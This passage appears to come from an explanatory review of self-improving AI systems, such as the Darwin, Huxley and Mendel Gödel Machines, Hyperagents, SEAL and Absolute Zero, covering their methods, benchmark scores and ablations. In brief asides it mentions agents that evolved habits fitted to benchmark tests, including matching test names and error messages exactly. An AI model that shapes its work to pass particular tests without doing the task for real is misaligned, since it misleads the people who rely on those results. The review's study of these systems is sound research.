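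Editing running code is risky. The agent crashed in 4 of 100 trials, usually after breaking its own improvement procedure. Its score dropped temporarily in 92 trials, and in 14 it finished worse than it began. The agent could also abandon an approach that wasn't working. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, it tried six times to improve the language model's answers and failed each time. It then replaced that part of its code with an ordinary search algorithm and solved every puzzle.

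Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started from a more capable programming agent that could edit files, run commands and delegate work to sub-agents. In each round, the best agent so far analyzes the results of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and edits its own code to implement it. Agents are ranked by a score that gives accuracy half the weight and cost and speed a quarter each, with a penalty for any task that takes longer than five minutes.

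The agent worked on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. All SWE-bench scores here come from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's score rose unevenly from 17 percent to a high of 53 percent in round 14. It had scored 47 percent in round 9 but only 27 percent in round 13.

Part of this gain came from replacing a slow editing method. The first agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it, which used up much of the five minutes. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early improvement came from faster editing and lower costs, which ordinary SWE-bench scores reflect less.

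The paper also reports "saturation" on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, a different kind of task, where the agent hardly improved. It mostly passed these questions to a reasoning model, o3-mini, which scored 87 and 79 percent on its own. The agent's initial average was 76 percent, and some of the reasoning steps it added may have interfered with the model's own reasoning. A scaffold has little to contribute when the model already does the task well. On SWE-bench, the runs were too short to show where progress would stop.

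The hardest part was getting the agent to propose good changes. Early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, often continued with variations on it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine addresses this problem by keeping many versions of itself, any of which can become the starting point for the next change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple agent. It used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round has five steps:

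1. **Choose a parent** from the archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. **Read the logs.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, including the official tests. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a feature request.
3. **Edit.** The parent receives this request as an ordinary programming task, with its own code as the project to change. The edited code is the child.
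4. **Test** the child on programming tasks.
5. **Store** the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The choice of parent is random but weighted. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children, its weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has seldom used. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

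| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 25.5% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 6.0% |

B is the most likely parent even though A has a higher score, because A has already had four chances to produce something better. C's chance of being chosen is small but never zero.

The acceptance rule is unusually lenient, since a child that scores worse than its parent still enters the archive. The score only affects how often the child becomes a parent. The system can therefore recover if a useful change lowers the score at first.

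Testing is expensive, at about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, so weak agents get short tests. Every child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

The tasks are not very varied. Of the 200, 153 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the rest from only two other projects.

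### Two changes it made to itself

The starting agent could only display or overwrite an entire file. To correct one line in a file of 2,000 lines, the model had to rewrite all 2,000. One self-edit let the agent view a chosen range of lines. A later one replaced the overwriting command with one that swaps a given piece of text for another. The new command works only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise it returns an error and leaves the file unchanged, so the agent can't edit the wrong passage by accident.

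The other major change, made over several generations, was to how the agent worked through a task. The starting agent made one attempt at each task and submitted the result. A descendant tried again if its solution was empty or changed only test files. A later version collected up to three valid solutions, ran the project's existing tests on each and used a language model to help choose the best. A still later version showed the model its previous attempts and their test results before a new attempt.

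The editing command should help with almost any programming task, including self-modification. The check for test files is more specialised because it mainly looks for paths that begin with "tests/". This works for Django but misses many test files in projects that keep them in inner folders, such as Astropy.

### What stayed fixed

The agent could rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but the language model's weights stayed fixed. It also couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, the benchmark tasks, the scoring, or the objective of solving more tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version might rewrite the code that trains its model, but they didn't try this because of the cost and complexity.

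The step that proposed changes was also fixed. Every feature request came from o1, which the researchers had prompted to propose general tools and avoid features specific to one project. The evolving agent therefore implemented improvements that o1 had chosen. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose its own failures.

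### Results, ablations and costs

After 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50.0 percent of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the starting agent. OpenHands, which people had designed around the same language model, was the best independently checked open-source agent of the time and solved 51.0 percent of the same tasks.

In a separate run, the researchers used Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, with o3-mini solving the tasks. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the small sample that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The full benchmark gives the better estimate of the improvement. The SWE-bench result has no such check because it comes from the tasks used in the search.

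To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran it with some of them removed or changed. These *ablations* gave the following best scores on the tasks used in the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
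| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Without it, one bad edit became the basis for all later ones, and the system hardly improved. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included versions from rounds 4 and 56 that had scored lower than their parents. Accepting only versions that outscored their parents would have ended this lineage before it produced the best agent.

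Comparing the full system with a version whose improver is fixed tests recursion more directly. The fixed version keeps an archive and still produces better programming agents, but the starting agent makes every edit. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, while the full system gained 30. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the improver to change, although the 11-point difference is some evidence that changing it helped.

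However, the full system's run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas the run with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. Both ran for 80 rounds, but better agents tend to cost more to run, partly because they may make several attempts at each task. With another $12,000, the cheaper version might have closed some of the performance gap, though Zhang and colleagues report that its progress had slowed early. They repeated the full system's run on Polyglot three times and got similar results, averaging 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These repeats don't show how much results vary for the versions with parts removed.

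More attempts per task also make the main result harder to interpret. An agent that writes three solutions and picks the best will usually beat one that writes only one, even with the same model and tools. The ablations don't include a starting agent with three attempts, so they can't separate the effect of extra attempts from the benefit of better tools. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) cites work finding that automatic changes to a scaffold sometimes do no better than using more computation on each task.

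### Using the improved scaffold with other models

If the self-edits were useful in general, they should also help other language models. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the model and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
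| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the improvements clearly carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained even more than the model used in the search, perhaps because the starting scaffold had prevented it from using its abilities. Zhang and colleagues interpret the Polyglot results as showing that the improvements carried over there too, but gains of little more than a point are weak evidence. The starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored slightly higher on Polyglot than the best agent with o3-mini after 80 rounds of self-modification.

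The improvements also carried over to other benchmarks and programming languages, which is the best evidence that the system had learned more than how to pass particular tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the one that evolved there. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0 to 24.5 percent. Another version, evolved only on Python exercises, did much better than the starting agent in other languages.

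### How these scores compare with late 2026

A score of 50 percent on SWE-bench was respectable in early 2025, but in Vals AI's ranking *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), last updated on 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0 percent and two other models score above 96 percent. All three use Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold, so most of the progress since 2025 must have come from better models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a score of 93.3 percent on Polyglot for a later system that uses the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

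Scores this high are no longer a good way to compare leading agents. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark because some of its tests are flawed and its tasks have leaked into the models' training data, according to *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Agents still do much worse on private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results for eight agents on a benchmark of ten tasks from companies' unpublished code. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model in the Claude Code scaffold, had a success rate of 38.8 percent.

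Scaffolds still matter even with much better models. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use. But a strong agent has less room to improve. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists Live-SWE-agent, which raised its score from 70.6 to 75.4 percent by creating new tools while it works.

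A model can be too weak for any scaffold to help. Zhou let a fixed language model rewrite its own scaffold for several text-based games. The model's progress rose by 15 to 39 points on moderately difficult games but did not improve on NetHack, a very hard dungeon game, where the model rarely did well enough to show which changes helped.

### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

The case for recursion in these systems depends on agents getting better at improving themselves as they get better at programming. Sakana AI's article *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, about a system the company helped develop, treats higher scores on programming tasks as showing that the agent has also become better at improving itself. In their paper on the system, Zhang and colleagues call this link a "key assumption".

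The assumption is plausible because, to add a feature to its scaffold, the agent has to find the relevant code, understand how its parts fit together and change them without breaking anything, much as it does in a SWE-bench task.

In the experiments, the evolved agents seem to have been better at modifying themselves without breaking their basic functions. In the full system, 51.3 percent of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent made every edit. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two versions edited different parents and followed different requests. A child that still works is also not necessarily better than its parent.

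Zelikman and colleagues had already warned that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself. A SWE-bench task describes a specific problem, and tests can check the solution within minutes. Self-modification also requires deciding what is worth changing, and a good decision may improve results only several generations later. An agent could become excellent at solving the problems it is given without getting better at choosing what to change, and programming scores would reveal little about that ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine left that choice to o1.

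A change that helps an agent on the benchmark can also be useless or even harmful for self-modification. Rejecting any solution that changes only test files makes sense on SWE-bench, where the task is always to repair the program. But if an agent's own tests were inadequate, it might need better ones, and this rule would reject a change that only added them.

A more direct test would measure self-modification separately. Researchers could give the starting agent and the best agent identical copies of a scaffold, the same feature requests and the same budget, and compare the resulting agents on new tasks. They could then repeat the test without feature requests, so that each agent had to choose its own changes.

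## Whether the improver itself improves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) assumed that an agent's programming scores track its ability to improve itself. Researchers have since tested this assumption by comparing agents' scores with their descendants' results, and by freezing an improver and measuring what it can produce.

### A good score is a poor guide to good descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, examined the finished family trees of three self-improving coding systems. For each agent, they recorded the best success rate among its descendants. They then calculated the linear correlation between this rate and the system's own measure of the agent's promise.

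| System | Measure of promise | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The scores of its whole family | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These figures give more weight to agents that attempted more tasks. Without the weighting, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead on SWE-bench narrows (0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41), while its lead on Polyglot widens.

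To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own results and the entire branch containing its best descendant from the family measure. The comparison still has two weaknesses. Each system grew its own tree, so the three correlations describe different sets of agents. All the branches also inherit code from the same ancestor, so a good scaffold raises the whole family's scores even if it does nothing to help later edits. The family measure therefore predicts future scores but doesn't isolate skill at self-modification.

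### Choosing parents by family

Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a *clade*, a concept that the machine takes from the biologist Julian Huxley. Wang and colleagues define the *clade metaproductivity* (CMP) of an agent *a* in a tree T as

CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′), over a and all its descendants when the search ends ].

U is an agent's true success rate, and E is the average over the ways the search might continue after *a* produces its next child. This form of the definition assumes that the system can identify the best agent at the end.

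Nobody can calculate this average in advance, so the machine estimates it from the results so far. If *a* and its descendants have solved S(a) tasks and failed F(a), the estimate is

S(a) / (S(a) + F(a)).

The machine doesn't simply pick the family with the highest estimate, because a family with few results may be better than it looks. Instead it uses *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random number for every agent and expands the agent with the largest one:

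θ(a) ~ Beta(τ(1 + S(a)), τ(1 + F(a)))

The beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1 that cluster around the family's success rate, more tightly as results accumulate. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so the choice becomes less random as the budget runs out.

A small invented tree shows the effect. The starting agent has two children, A and B, each of which has two children. Every agent has attempted ten tasks.

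| Agent | Own successes | Family successes | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 4 of 10 | 34 of 70 | 49% |
| A | 6 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| A1 and A2 | 3 of 10 each | 3 of 10 each | 30% each |
| B | 4 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| B1 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| B2 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

A's own score is higher than B's, but A's children got worse while B's got better. With τ = 1, A draws from Beta(13, 19) and B from Beta(19, 13), so B's number is larger about 94 percent of the time. If the draws used only each agent's own results, B's would be larger about 20 percent of the time. B2 is the most likely parent overall, although its estimate rests on only ten tasks.

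The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from editing. It runs one test task at a time, while the Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new child on at least ten. It chooses which agent to test with the same kind of draw, but based on each agent's own successes and failures. It creates a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of existing agents, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

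### The theorem about the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the success rate of the final agent counts, and the system earns nothing before then.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened earlier.
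- The machine fully knows its utility function and its finite budget.
- Proofs cost nothing, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

In this setting, the machine repeatedly compares a parent with its newest child and keeps one as the next parent. Every later agent descends from the one it keeps, so the CMP of each option is the expected success rate of the final agent if the machine chooses that option. Choosing the option with the higher CMP is the best possible decision, and the one a Gödel machine would prove correct. If the values are equal, the machine keeps the parent.

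The theorem makes CMP a sensible quantity to estimate, but it assumes that finding proofs takes no resources. Knowing the true CMP would also require knowing how the whole search is likely to turn out. The theorem doesn't show that an average of past results accurately estimates CMP, which depends on the best agent still to come.

### Scores and computing time

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, the same language models and up to 800 tests:

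| System | SWE-bench score | Processor hours | Polyglot score | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

Computing time is lower than the Darwin Gödel Machine's by a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot. Part of this reduction comes from running tests and edits in parallel, which has little to do with recursion. The lead in scores is small. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the difference between 56.7 percent and 53.3 percent is two tasks, and the results have no error bars.

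A longer run used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The resulting agent then solved 40.1 percent of 207 tasks that the search had not used, from a related benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. The starting agent solved 34.8 percent. SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, solved 39.6 percent with the same model, one task fewer than the resulting agent.

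None of these comparisons includes a version with a fixed improver, so better choices of parent could explain the whole advantage. The researchers did find changes to the improver when they read the agents' code. One agent had rewritten its procedure so that a single instruction to modify itself led to several rounds of modification, but they didn't measure whether this helped.

### Comparing failures before editing

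In both the Darwin and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent edits itself after a diagnosis of one failed task. The archive contains far more evidence than that. The Mendel Gödel Machine, published in August 2026, keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but gives the agent records to compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, describe two kinds of comparison:

- *Reaction-norm mutation* shows an agent its own work on two tasks, at least one of which it failed, and asks for a weakness that explains the pattern.
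- *Cross-lineage hybridization* shows an agent how a member of another family line handled a task that the agent failed. The system doesn't copy any code between them. The agent has to work out what the other one did differently and adapt its own code.

When all the methods are available, the system picks each comparison 45 percent of the time and a single failure the remaining 10 percent.

In one case, two family lines of agents failed a JavaScript exercise about chess queens. One line later evolved the habit of matching the exact function names, expected values and error messages in the tests, and solved the exercise. An agent in the other line compared its own failure with this success, and its child then solved the exercise too.

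Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why comparison should help. Suppose a scaffold has 100 parts, each task depends on 5 of them, and one faulty part causes a failure. A single failure narrows the fault to 5 parts, so an agent that picks one at random is right 20 percent of the time. If the same fault causes two failures, it must be among the parts that both tasks need. On average there are

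1 + (5 − 1)²/(100 − 1) ≈ 1.16

such parts, which raises the chance to at least 86 percent. But if the two failures have different causes, the comparison can mislead the agent.

On Polyglot, 24 self-edits and 200 tests raised the agent's score from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on the 60 tasks used in the search. The language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did not change. The final agent solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark, or 93.3 percent, so it did about as well on the tasks outside the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 percent on the 60 tasks with the same budget. On SWE-bench, the agent's score rose from 68.3 to 78.3 percent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3 percent.

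The improvements also carried over to harder tasks. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot raised the model's score from 16.7 to 26.7 percent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold lowered it to 13.3 percent.

It is less clear how much each comparison contributed. The Polyglot score was 79.7 percent without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6 percent without cross-lineage hybridization. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses neither and scored 77.9 percent, so removing hybridization alone apparently did more harm than removing both. Chance differences between runs could easily produce this, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few repeated runs.

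They also tried Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised in programming, which improved its SWE-bench score only from 33.3 to 41.7 percent. The researchers suggest that self-improvement depends on diagnosing failures as well as writing code, and that this model is weaker at diagnosis. Comparing two models that started from very different scores can't establish this, but the result is a reason to doubt that programming scores measure the ability to self-improve.

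The Mendel Gödel Machine scored 15 points higher than the Huxley-Gödel Machine on Polyglot, which shows that a better improver can matter a great deal. However, the gain came from a change that people made to the improver. The agents could not invent new kinds of comparison for the search to use.

### Scoring an edit before running it

An improver that could recognise bad edits before testing them would save much of the cost of the search. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, from October 2026, tests a simple predictor of this kind. A separate model turns the text of each proposed edit into a list of numbers, which the program reduces to eight, e₁ to e₈. With r as the parent's success rate, the predicted score is

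v = b + w₀r + w₁e₁ + … + w₈e₈.

To set the coefficients, the system first tests 96 edits, each four times on 16 tasks. The coefficients then stay fixed. In each of 24 rounds, the language model proposes eight edits, and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

The predictions were only modestly accurate, and their rank correlation with the measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34. On held-out tasks from HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4o scored 87.0 percent with the resulting scaffold, up from 81.2 percent at the start. A search that chose parents by the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule reached 85.1 percent with the same number of program checks. Over twelve runs, the 1.9-point difference had a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.9 to 4.7, so it could be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods scored 86.6 and 86.5 percent.

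Setting the coefficients used most of the budget, including 6,144 of the 9,280 checks on Polyglot. The saving would be greater if one predictor could be reused across many searches. The predictor estimates only how well the edited agent will do immediately, so it could reject an edit that would lead to better agents several generations later. It also doesn't learn from the edits tested during the search.

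### Making the improver part of the editable program

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system whose improver can rewrite itself. A *hyperagent* is a single program that contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, the improver. The improver can edit any part of this program. It also decides what to change, which the Darwin Gödel Machine left to a fixed step written by people.

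The first improver was deliberately crude. It was a language model with a command line and a file editor, instructed in one sentence to modify any part of the code. It had access to the archive, earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining. The language model, tasks, scoring, number of rounds and rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

Zhang and colleagues wanted tasks at which an agent could improve without getting better at editing code. In *paper review*, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In *robot reward design*, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. The robot's task during the search was to walk forward, and the held-out task was to raise its body as high as possible.

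The table gives median scores on held-out tests after 100 rounds, with 95 percent confidence intervals from five runs:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Improver fixed at its first version | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
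| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The full system did significantly better on both tasks than the control with a fixed improver. Five runs are close to the fewest that could produce a statistically significant result in this test.

The zeros in paper review exaggerate the progress. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because its language model couldn't judge papers. A coin toss would score about 0.5 on these accept-or-reject decisions, so the rise from there to 0.71 is a better measure of improved judgment. The scoring rules also magnified early failures, because an agent that failed a short first test in either task received zero for all remaining tests in both.

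The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, whose fixed step the researchers rewrote for each task, is a more demanding comparison. Hyperagents had higher medians, but the differences were not significant. The system therefore turned a very poor improver into one about as good as the hand-adapted one. On the full Polyglot benchmark, where the original Darwin Gödel Machine needed no adaptation, hyperagents scored 26.7 percent and the older system scored 30.7 percent.

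Rewarding height directly produces a robot that stands as tall as it can. Hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that trained the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted system often wrote ones that trained it only to stand. The scores only partly reflect this difference.

The improver also wrote itself a tracker to compare average scores across generations and a memory to store conclusions and plans. In one note, it recorded that generation 55 had judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced, and it proposed combining the two. Two generations later, it noted that an attempted correction had gone too far, because the agent now accepted 94 percent of papers.

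### Measuring the improver by itself

A better final agent could result from a better improver or from a better task agent that the improver happened to inherit. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues introduced *improvement@k*, or imp@k. An improver M gets a starting task agent A and may produce up to k new ones, A₁ to Aₖ, by editing A and its descendants. M itself stays fixed throughout. The measure is

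imp@k = max score(Aᵢ) − score(A), for i from 1 to k.

The experiments used validation tasks to choose the best agent and separate test tasks to measure the scores. If an improver starts from an agent that scores 0.2 and its best agent scores 0.5, its imp@k is 0.3.

The researchers took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They chose one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, favouring those whose descendants had improved the most within a few generations. They then measured imp@50 with different parts of the hyperagent carried over:

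| Part carried over | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

This is the best evidence so far that a system has improved its own improver. The worst of the five evolved improvers achieved a gain of 0.55, while the original improver's best was 0.13. The evolved improvers had never worked on mathematics grading, so their advantage must come from something more general than knowledge of that task. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of 0.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.010.

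Formatting affects this result too, because the starting grader also scored zero for answers in the wrong format. Part of the 0.62 gain therefore comes from fixing the output format, which the original improver usually failed to do in 50 attempts. But random guessing among the four possible grades would score about 0.25, and the evolved improvers' graders did much better than that. The measure also counts agents, not the computing used to make them, so an improver that uses more computing on each edit could score higher without using it more efficiently.

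### One measured round

After rewriting itself for up to 100 rounds, an improver was measurably better at producing task agents. If those rounds together count as one recursive step, the next question is whether the better improver can produce an even better one.

Zhang and colleagues let the evolved hyperagents keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. The best graders had a median score of 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720). Hyperagents that started from the original, crude improver reached 0.610 (interval 0.510 to 0.680), and the difference was not significant. The evolved improvers had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds while frozen. Starting with them gave the search a head start, but there is no clear evidence that improving them further helped.

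This kind of recursion has therefore been observed to a depth of one round. A family tree may contain many successive edits to the improver, but imp@k compares only the original with one later version from each run. It can't show whether the improver got better steadily, made one large gain when it acquired a memory, or had stopped improving by the end. Testing models that predict accelerating progress requires measurements at several points. Zhang and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

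The second round may have failed to show a gain because mathematics grading had little room for improvement, though some was still possible. A grader designed by people scored 0.670 on the same test. Combining it with an evolved improver and running 200 more rounds raised its score to 0.700 and its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. The hyperagents that had started without the hand-made grader did not find this improvement.

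## Models that train on what they generate

Hyperagents and the other coding agents that rewrite their scaffolds all keep the language model's weights fixed. Another group of systems changes the weights, by training a model on text that it generated. Most of them repeat the same loop:

1. The model generates tasks, answers or both.
2. A program, an answer key or another model scores the results.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring results more likely.
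4. The updated model starts again at step 1.

These models supply their own training data, but an ordinary training algorithm computes the changes to their weights, unlike in a self-referential weight matrix, which computes its own changes.

### AlphaZero and STaR

*Self-play* is training in which a system supplies its own opponents or problems. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi or Go. In each position, its network suggested moves, and a search program looked ahead to find better ones. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which improved later searches. Within 24 hours, AlphaZero played all three games at a superhuman level.

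Few tasks allow scoring as good as AlphaZero's. The rules determine the result of every game without error and with almost no computation. Winning is also the whole goal, so training can't raise the score without raising the utility. Because the opponent is always about equally strong, the games never become too easy to learn from.

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues used a similar loop to train a language model to reason. Their method, STaR, has the model write out its reasoning for a set of questions, then trains it on the attempts that reach the known correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe this method as the basis of later work on self-training.

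An answer key is a weaker check than the rules of chess, because it covers only the final answer. Suppose a model can work out 40 percent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. On average, it will guess right on another 15 percent of the set. If it trains on every attempt that reached the correct answer, 15 of every 55 of those attempts, or 27 percent, will contain reasoning that didn't lead to the answer.

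### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) learns to write the text it trains on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit, and the copy then answers questions without seeing the passage.

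In the outer loop, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and training reinforces the one that helped most for each passage. The inner updates serve only to score the self-edits, so the model carries a better way of writing self-edits into the next round, but not the facts in the passages.

After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues compared SEAL with other ways of teaching the same 7-billion-weight model new passages:

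| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0% | 43.8% |

A small model learned to write training data that helped it about as much as data from a much larger model. But nearly half of the gain on single passages came before the outer training began, and further rounds brought diminishing returns.

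In a second experiment, the self-edit was a choice of settings for learning a visual puzzle from a few examples, such as whether to add rotated copies and how fast to train. With five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles, the success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 percent. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and settings chosen by people solved all of them. SEAL had therefore learned to choose good settings from a given set of options, which is much easier than learning to solve such puzzles in general.

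SEAL's improver does change, because the model gets better at writing self-edits. But people wrote the prompts, supplied the questions and answers, and chose the algorithms for both loops. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that modifies the system, whereas SEAL's can only supply data and settings to a fixed update procedure. The method is also slow, since scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds of training and testing.

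### A model that sets its own problems

SEAL depends on people for its questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed this dependence for problems that a computer can check. One model both proposes and solves tasks about short Python programs. If a program doubles a number and adds 1, for example, the input 4 gives the output 9. From this the system can make three kinds of task:

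- Predict the output from the program and the input.
- Find an input that produces the output 9.
- Write the program, given a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs.

Python runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if it fails or gives two different results. It also checks the solver's answers. If the solver succeeds on a fraction r of its attempts at a task, the proposer's reward is

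1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, while an impossible or trivial task earns nothing. As the solver improves, old tasks earn less and the proposer has to find harder ones.

People supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. The best comparable model trained on problems people had collected scored 48.6 percent. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent even though every training task was about code.

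"Zero" refers only to this last stage of training, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, but Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion, gained only 3.2. The system learned which tasks to set and how to solve them, but people fixed the three kinds of task, the reward formulas, the training algorithm and Python's role as the checker.

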